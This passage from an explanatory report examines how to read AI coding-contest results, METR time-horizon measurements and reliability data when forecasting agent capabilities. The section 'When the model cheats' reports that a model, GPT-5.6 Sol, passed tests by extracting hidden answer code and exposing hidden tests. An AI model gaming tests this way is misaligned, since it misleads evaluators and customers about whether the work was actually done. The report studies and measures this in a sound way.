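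o3's result was still a best-of-many result, and OpenAI obtained it after the contest, although it used a model whose training data ended before the contest and searched that data for the problems. A live result soon pointed the same way. At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

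### Simulated ratings and live placings

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also gave o3 a Codeforces rating of 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors. o3 didn't earn this rating by entering contests. OpenAI ran it on 12 past contests and worked out where it would have finished, which meant making several choices:

- o3 could submit ten programs per problem, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed all the hidden tests. Human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest.
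- A learned scoring function picked the ten from 1,162 programs.
- Faster solutions earn more points, but a model's speed depends on how many chips it uses. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed submissions.

The third choice was fairly cautious, since OpenAI estimated that using o3's own speed on a very large cluster would have produced a higher rating. The first two matter more for judging how o3 does on a single attempt. For each problem, the paper lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, or 72%, but the average success rate of a single program across all 102 was 45%.

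On 11 of the problems it solved, fewer than 5% of its programs were correct. On one of these, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, yet the scoring function ranked a correct one first. That selection is impressive and counts as part of the system's ability, but a user who asked the model for one program for that problem would have received a wrong one more than 99% of the time.

Selection also had a large effect on o1-ioi's rating. The rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 after a filter removed programs that failed the example tests, and 2214 with the full selection method. By the rating formula, o1-ioi with the full method would finish ahead of o1-ioi without selection 91% of the time.

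The simulated rating is good evidence about success rates on that kind of problem, because the simulation covered 102 problems and recorded the failures. But a company running a simulation can choose the model version, the contests and the scoring assumptions, even after seeing some results. In a live contest, the problems are new and the company can't start again if the run goes badly.

A live contest has only a few problems, one placing doesn't show how often the system would do as well again, and a company that enters without announcing it may not report a poor result. The most convincing evidence would be a supervised entry that the company announced beforehand, followed by several more runs on the same problems.

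### Contest results from 2025 and 2026

At the ICPC world finals in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). OpenAI's entry solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it had competed in an onsite AI track with the same time limit and judging as the teams. It solved 11 of the problems on the first submission for each, and the hardest on the ninth.

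Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that two models produced that record, with GPT-5 solving 11 problems and an experimental model solving the last. The models could run code but had no internet access. The system selected which answers to submit, so a "first submission" wasn't necessarily the first program it wrote.

Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, competed online under the organizers' guidance and started ten minutes after the university teams. It solved ten problems in a combined time of 677 minutes. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that this result would have placed it second among the universities.

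In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo against 12 of the world's best programmers. One division sets open-ended problems, where contestants try to score as high as they can, and the other requires exact solutions. A year earlier OpenAI came second in the open-ended division, and its models weren't good enough to enter the other, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI sponsored the 2026 event and took part in an exhibition match, but it competed live against the finalists.

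In the division for exact solutions, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder reports that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which was about to go on sale, with a small amount of software that let it use more computing during the contest. The result was therefore a better guide to what customers would soon have than a win by a specially trained model would have been, although customers wouldn't necessarily get the same amount of computing.

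Different problems were hard for people and for the model. The model quickly solved problem C, which no human solved, but needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve problem D, which at least one person solved. A forecaster can't assume that a model that has solved the hardest problem for people will solve the others easily.

The IOI result from August 2026 comes with much more detail. A team from the chip company NVIDIA ran its system on the problems during the contest and scored 535.4 out of 600, with the gold threshold at 361.12. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The team believes this was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human score on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial, and the organizers didn't supervise it.

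NVIDIA's system followed the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it used up to 760 of the company's GB300 chips. For each problem, it could write 200 programs in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. It submitted ten programs after each round and used their scores to guide the next. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the system and the people it was compared with did not have equal resources.

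In five further runs after the contest, a standard version of the system averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live win was therefore not a fluke, although at least one of the later runs would have finished just behind Xu.

Submitting a single program per problem would have scored much worse. On the previous year's problems, the model used in the live run scored 52.8% with one program per problem, or about 317 points, when gold required 438.3. The team had accepted a drop in the one-program score from 59.4% to 52.8% in exchange for a compressed model that ran 3.7 times as fast. That trade is sensible for a contest that allows 50 submissions per problem, but poor for a user who wants a single correct answer.

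### From contests to software work

Contest results were a correct sign that models would also get better at more ordinary programming. In its 2025 paper, OpenAI tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark that Devin had attempted. o3, the strongest model on Codeforces, also did best there, scoring 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. The models had up to five tries to produce each fix, so these are not strictly first-attempt results.

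From GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's models improved less on whole projects than in programming contests. They rose from the 11th to the 89th percentile on Codeforces, but their first-attempt success rate on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects, rose only from about 51% to 64%. The comparison is rough because percentiles and success rates are different scales. Astra also provides no example tests, so a system can't filter its programs as it would in a contest.

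Later models show a similar mismatch. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that GDPx's makers called bad at software engineering, came out after OpenAI's AtCoder win.

A contest problem states everything the program has to do, and nobody needs the program after it passes. Software projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and have to look after the code afterwards. They may reject a change that passes every test if it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or fixes a slightly different problem from the one users reported.

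Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. Li and colleagues examined programs that had passed all the tests in two older benchmarks. They found that 30% were wrong in HumanEval, the benchmark on which OpenAI had tested Codex, and 60% were wrong in the other. For their own benchmark they generated many more tests, which reduced the share of wrong programs to 4%. A further 42% gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's limits.

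Tests can also reject correct solutions. This was one reason for creating SWE-bench Verified, since some of the original tests were too specific.

Weak tests distort results most when correct programs are rare. Suppose tests wrongly accept one in 200 incorrect programs. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 0.5% of those that pass will be wrong, but if one program in 200 is correct, about half of those that pass will be. So a best-of-many result on a hard problem needs better tests than an ordinary success on an easy one.

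For a forecast about software work, it helps to separate two rates:

share of changes accepted = share that pass the tests × share of passing changes that maintainers accept

If, for example, 80% of an agent's changes pass and maintainers accept half of those, they accept 40% overall. Writing more programs and filtering them can raise the pass rate, but it does little to raise the share of passing changes that maintainers accept, because maintainers don't want to review 50 versions of every change. Contest scores provide no direct evidence about that share, and neither does Cognition's count of merged changes, which leaves out the rejected ones.

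A software team can measure both rates by running the same kind of blind trial as the law firm on past change requests. The team would record how many of the agent's changes pass the tests, and maintainers would review only the ones that pass. Maintainers also reject some of their colleagues' changes, so the agent's acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the human rate for comparison.

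## Reading time-horizon measurements

A software team delegating work to an AI agent needs to know how large a job the agent can handle. Exam and contest scores are a poor guide because the questions are short. METR, a research nonprofit, tests agents on tasks that take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. It works out how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer, then reports the length at which the rate reaches 50%, called the agent's 50% time horizon.

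*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, but it finishes some that take a person two days. To judge how surprising such a success is, a forecaster needs the agent's success rates across task lengths as well as its horizon.

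### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. **Choose the tasks.** The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.
2. **Time people.** METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
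3. **Run the agent.** The agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR checks them for cheating. (Another METR account gives eight as the typical number.)
4. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

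METR counts every run, including the failures, so the curve, unlike most contest results, estimates success on a first attempt.

### What GPT-5's curve predicted

The curve for each model depends on two numbers, the 50% horizon (h) and the steepness (β). For a task that takes people a time t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

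horizon at rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When p is 50%, 1/p − 1 equals 1, so the horizon is h. When p is 80%, 1/p − 1 equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon for a model with β = 1 and half of it for a model with β = 2.

METR published its first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.81.

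A task that takes a person 16 hours is seven times as long as GPT-5's horizon, but METR's curve still gives GPT-5 a 17% chance of completing it. If GPT-5 tried six different tasks of that length, once each, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.83^6, or about 67%. A video of GPT-5 finishing two days' worth of human work would therefore be consistent with METR's figure, even though it might look like proof that the figure was far too low.

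The video would also do little to distinguish GPT-5 from a much stronger model. A model with a 12-hour horizon and the same steepness would succeed on about 44% of 16-hour tasks and have a 97% chance of at least one success in six. The likelihood ratio between the two models is only about 1.4 if the video shows the best of six tasks, but it would be 2.6 if the company had announced a single attempt in advance. At least five successes in six would be strong evidence against the curve, which gives that result a chance of about 1 in 1,400.

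The formula also gives a horizon for very high success rates, such as about half a minute for GPT-5 at 99%. But this is only an extrapolation. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be well below 1%, because if even 2% were impossible, every model would look unreliable.

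### Why repeating one task is different

The 67% figure is for six different tasks. Six runs of the same task are much less informative, because an agent tends to get the same result each time.

METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

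GPT-5 solved about two-thirds of the tasks at least once in six runs, and about a third every time. If each run had been an independent 50% chance, it would have solved 98% at least once and only 1.6% every time.

The same pattern shows up across the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's data on 26 AI models. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

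A company that shows its agent completing one long task six times out of six has shown that the agent is good at that task. The agent may still fail every time on another task of the same length. But a team with a recurring two-hour job may find that an agent with a two-hour horizon does it every time, and a few trial runs would be enough to suggest this.

### What counts as a two-hour task

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An announcement that an agent ran unattended for 30 hours therefore doesn't give its horizon. The forecaster needs to know how long the same job would take a person.

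Time horizons also compare AI with people who are new to the project. METR's professionals averaged about five years of relevant experience, but they knew little about the particular task, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

A set of separate short problems is not a long task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's perfect score in the five-hour ICPC final counts as twelve successes on shorter tasks. Debugging a complicated system is closer to what METR means by a long task, because each fix can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

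Horizons also vary between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' visual perception was poor. A forecaster can't apply a software horizon to office work without testing the model on office work.

Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Maintainers similarly reject some changes that pass every test.

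### Why the figures are uncertain

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). With an interval that wide, a forecaster can't tell whether the tasks the model completes half the time would take a person most of a working day or more than a working week.

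One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* pointed out that only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar criticism of the earlier suite in December 2025. It counted only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

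Changing the tasks also changes the measured horizon. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. If the steepness of the fitted curve stayed the same, GPT-5's predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks would rise from 17% to 23%.

Alexander Barry examined several other sources of error in a March 2026 note for METR. METR had just corrected one of them, a mistaken penalty for steep curves in the fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

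The fitted curve can also give strange results when no one has made a mistake. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and those failures make the logistic curve shallower. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the GPT-5 example, if the 50% horizon was right but the true 80% horizon was 50 minutes instead of 25, the curve would give the model about a 6% chance on a 16-hour task. The chance of at least one success in six attempts would be about 33%, so a long success would be less likely than the original curve suggests, but still not strange.

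The human times are rough too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four. In a noisy set, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including these failures raised horizons by 28–47%.

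Contamination is harder to rule out. When Barry left out the tasks whose solutions were public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and most other models' horizons barely changed. Barry suspected that a handful of tasks suited Opus 4.6, which was generally good at making programs perform better. That explanation is plausible, but it means a few tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the model's horizon.

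### When the model cheats

An agent can also pass METR's tests without doing the work. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and the results differed enormously.

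| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for defeating the test.

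The first row is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to delegate work, because a customer who asked for working software would reject a program that only tricked the tests. Someone forecasting what the model could do with better instructions or supervision can't learn that from these runs. METR turned to other evidence, including OpenAI's benchmark scores and the general trend in AI, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models.

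A headline that gave its horizon as 270 hours would have badly misled a forecaster. Ignoring the test would have done the same, because even the lower figure was far above the two or three hours that METR had measured for GPT-5 a year earlier.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the figures

Kwa accepts that time-horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote of having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On this account, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

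Kwa still defends the rate of growth. The tasks in the original study varied in length by a factor of about 10,000, and models' horizons grew from seconds to hours. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time would be the same. The long-run trend would hardly change if GPT-2's horizon were three seconds rather than half a second.

ErnestScribbler's re-analysis supports this. Errors in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the longest tasks look too short compared with the others and could change the doubling time as well.

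Kwa mentions a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The times for most of the longest tasks are estimates, so a consistent error in them would distort the growth of recent models' horizons more than the growth of older models' horizons. The recent trend is therefore less certain than the long-run trend. When METR changed its task suite, its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while its estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

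Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal improvements. They use the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

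Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, by all twelve measures they used. The horizon estimates changed most for GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly changed for the strongest models. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-5's original 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside the flat stretch, so a small change in its success rate could have changed that figure a lot.

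Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises very steeply, among tasks that take people days or weeks. A forecaster who extends the trend beyond the task lengths METR has tested assumes that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate.

### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported METR's first results from a new set of tasks. METR had known for some time that it needed new tasks, because most of those behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* explained.

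The new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling in the original paper, but only slightly faster than the pace METR had already measured for models released since 2023. The update is therefore better evidence of continued rapid growth than of a sudden acceleration.

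In the original paper's extrapolation, which Kwa still defended in early 2026, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 167 hours takes about two doublings. Models would get there in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even at the older pace. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and METR's earlier estimates were often wrong by a factor of two or more, so these dates could easily be off by several months.

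The results were weaker where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models made some progress on designing tests. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". A forecaster shouldn't read much into one borderline grade, but shouldn't treat the earlier failures as permanent either. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them. METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

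A likely reason for the difference is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. METR's older tasks all have automatic graders, so they are the kind of work this training helps with most. Sayash Kapoor of the CRUX project welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

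Evidence from inside AI companies supports this. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons for real work as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours).

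The exact ratios are uncertain. Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, not from METR's tests of those models, and the companies don't choose or grade tasks as METR does. Even if the true ratio were a quarter of Naam's, it would still matter a great deal to anyone planning to delegate ordinary research work. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that this horizon also doubles every 3.6 months.

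METR's trend is the best evidence available for forecasts about long software tasks with automatic tests, but a blind trial like the law firm's would be a better guide for forecasts about a particular company's work.

### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The four questions about exam scores give different answers for contests and time horizons.

| Question | Exam scores | Contest results | Time horizons |
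|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the tasks?** | Exam boards, but a company can choose which exams to report. | Contest organizers, who write new problems. A company can choose which contests to enter or simulate. | METR, which mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. |
| **How many attempts did the model get?** | Often one answer per question, though testers may try several prompts or average several runs. | Often dozens of submissions per problem, chosen from hundreds or thousands of programs. | About six runs per task, with every failure counted. |
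| **Which humans are the comparison?** | People who took the exam. The percentile depends heavily on whether they include repeat takers and those who failed. | Contestants working under the same time limit, from regular Codeforces users to the world's best. | Skilled professionals who are new to the task. For most of the longest tasks, METR has only an estimate of their time. |
| **How far is the test from the work in the forecast?** | Far from most jobs, which involve much more than answering questions. | Close to writing short programs, but far from maintaining software. | Fairly close to self-contained software projects, but far from work that depends on judgment or knowledge of an organization. |

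## Estimating the delay between a first success and dependable performance

After an AI agent first does a job, a forecaster may want to know when it will do that job dependably. The delay can range from nothing to more than a decade, depending on the job. Evidence for estimating the delay includes repeated runs of current models, research on how training turns rare successes into common ones, and the history of earlier first successes.

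### How wide the gap is today

*One Success Isn't Reliability* tested 18 models on its 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's tools, then a program checks whether the agent changed the right records and no others. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, more than any other model, but it solved only 13% in all 20 runs.

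| Model | First attempt | At least once in 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 94% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 89% | 7% |

The last column counts only tasks with a perfect record. The paper instead raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives Kimi K3 a higher figure of 17.6%.

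GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same first-attempt rate, but a single success is much stronger evidence of dependable performance for GPT-6 Astra. If someone watches one run of a randomly chosen task and it succeeds, the chance that the model solved that task all 20 times is 78% for GPT-6 Astra and 23% for Kimi K3. So for most of GPT-6 Astra's successes there may be no delay, and a few more runs of the same task would show this.

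Real customers would probably widen the gap, because the simulated customer always cooperates, never misremembers a fact and never changes its mind. More runs wouldn't solve this problem, because extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in accounting. Agents filled in 45 audit spreadsheets for invented companies, using an average of 179 files per company. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement the graders checked. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of first attempts, 87% of tasks at least once in eight runs, and 44% of tasks in all eight. For Kimi K3 the figures were 29%, 58% and zero.

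Letting an existing model reason for longer can close some of this gap. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of tasks on the first attempt and 76% at least once in eight attempts. At the maximum setting, it passed 71% on the first attempt. The average cost per attempt rose from $2.96 to $8.27, but eight medium attempts would have cost about $24, and someone would have had to pick out a successful one. Forecasters should therefore check whether a first success used the model's highest reasoning setting before assuming that dependable performance has to wait for a better model.

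### How training makes rare successes common

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. In a group of eight attempts, a model with a 1% success rate has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 83% for a model with a 20% success rate. A first success therefore suggests that the model may soon succeed often enough for training to improve it on that task.

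*One Success Isn't Reliability* also describes training Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on tasks of the same kind. The researchers left out training tasks that the model almost always failed or almost always solved. After training on 187 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate on the 507 test tasks rose from 52% to 61%. It would have reached 89% if it had learned to solve every task that it could previously solve at least once in 20 runs, so one round of training closed about a quarter of the gap.

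Researchers disagree about whether such training adds ability or only makes existing successes more frequent. If it only makes them more frequent, a model's best-of-many score today is a ceiling on the first-attempt score it can reach through training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current debate. It compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

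One study concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the starting model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning.

Some later work supports this view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from. Most of the improvement came from finishing before the length limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and about five of those successes held up.

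The same pattern appears in tests of factual knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models were far ahead of the starting model with up to 64 attempts per question, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper attributes this to the starting model already containing the facts but rarely recalling them.

Other results contradict the idea of a ceiling. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported that a model trained on mathematics and programming stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write precise specifications for programs. The trained model solved 88.2% of problems with eight attempts, while its starting model solved only 85.7% with 256. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

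Lucky guesses may also partly explain why Yue and colleagues saw the starting model overtake its trained versions, at least on problems with few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues saw the same pattern on probability problems when the starting model had thousands of attempts. But its result fell sharply when they counted only problems that a model solved at least 2.5% of the time.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the length of this delay depends on what the starting model can already do. Qu taught small models to perform two simple operations on five-digit strings, such as moving the first digit to the end, and then tested them on sequences of operations. Qu tested 18 versions, which differed in the underlying model and in how many examples of sequences they had seen. Before reinforcement learning began, each version attempted each of 150 problems 64 times.

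Nine versions solved none of the 150 test problems before training. Eight of them still scored zero after training, but the ninth, based on Google's Gemma, reached a first-attempt success rate of 48%. Qu later found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems before training. The nine versions with at least one early success all had a higher success rate on their first attempt after training than with 64 attempts before it. One rose from 2% with 64 attempts to 23% with one.

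Pass@k before training sets no upper limit on performance afterwards, and zero successes in 64 attempts can be misleading. But pass@k still has some predictive value. In 17 of 18 cases in Qu's experiment, whether a version had any early success correctly indicated whether it would improve. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) also found, in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Both studies help predict whether training will work, but not how many months it will take.

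### What happened to problems that AI had solved once

Forecasts usually concern next year's models, which may be built on a new base model and trained with more reinforcement learning. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems with known answers, gives some evidence about how early successes carry over from one model to the next.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that any model had solved on any run, which came to 57% of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone seemed unlikely to pass 50% however often it tried, and the article's author, Greg Burnham, estimated that all the models together would solve less than 70% even with unlimited runs. He wondered how much future progress would come from solving the same 57% more reliably, and how much from solving new problems.

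Results on Tier 4, the hardest 48 problems in the set, suggest that both happened. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that models had solved nine of these problems at least once, including one that only GPT-5 Pro had solved. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the total was 20, more than twice what a forecaster would have predicted by treating the first nine as the limit of what AI could do.

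But the problems already solved were a very good guide to which ones the next strong model would solve. Of the 20 problems solved at least once, earlier models had solved 18, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro added the other two. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, only one of them new, so it solved 17 of the 18 that earlier models had solved.

Leaked answers don't seem to explain this. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 OpenAI did not have, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Some of the 17 may already have been routine for the previous model, so comparing the two models doesn't show how quickly rare successes became common. GPT-5.4 Pro may also have solved the one new problem more through a shortcut than through mathematical skill, since it appears to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work.

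### Calculating the delay from time horizons

METR's time horizons make it possible to put a number on the delay. In METR's first figures for GPT-5, the 50% horizon of 137 minutes was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A later model will succeed at 80% of the 137-minute tasks once its 80% horizon has grown by that factor. So:

delay = doubling time × log2(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

A factor of 5.5 is about 2.5 doublings. The delay is about 17 months at METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, and about nine months at the recent pace of 3.6 months.

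A first success often comes long before the success rate reaches 50%. If a team makes ten attempts, an agent with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of giving them at least one success to announce. The curve that METR fits can also handle other starting points and targets. With β again as the steepness of the curve:

number of doublings = log2(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ β

For GPT-5, β was just over 0.81, which gives the following delays.

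| Success rate now | Target | Doublings | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 2.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 90% | 3.9 | 27 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 80% | 6.3 | 44 months | 23 months |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 | 54 months | 28 months |

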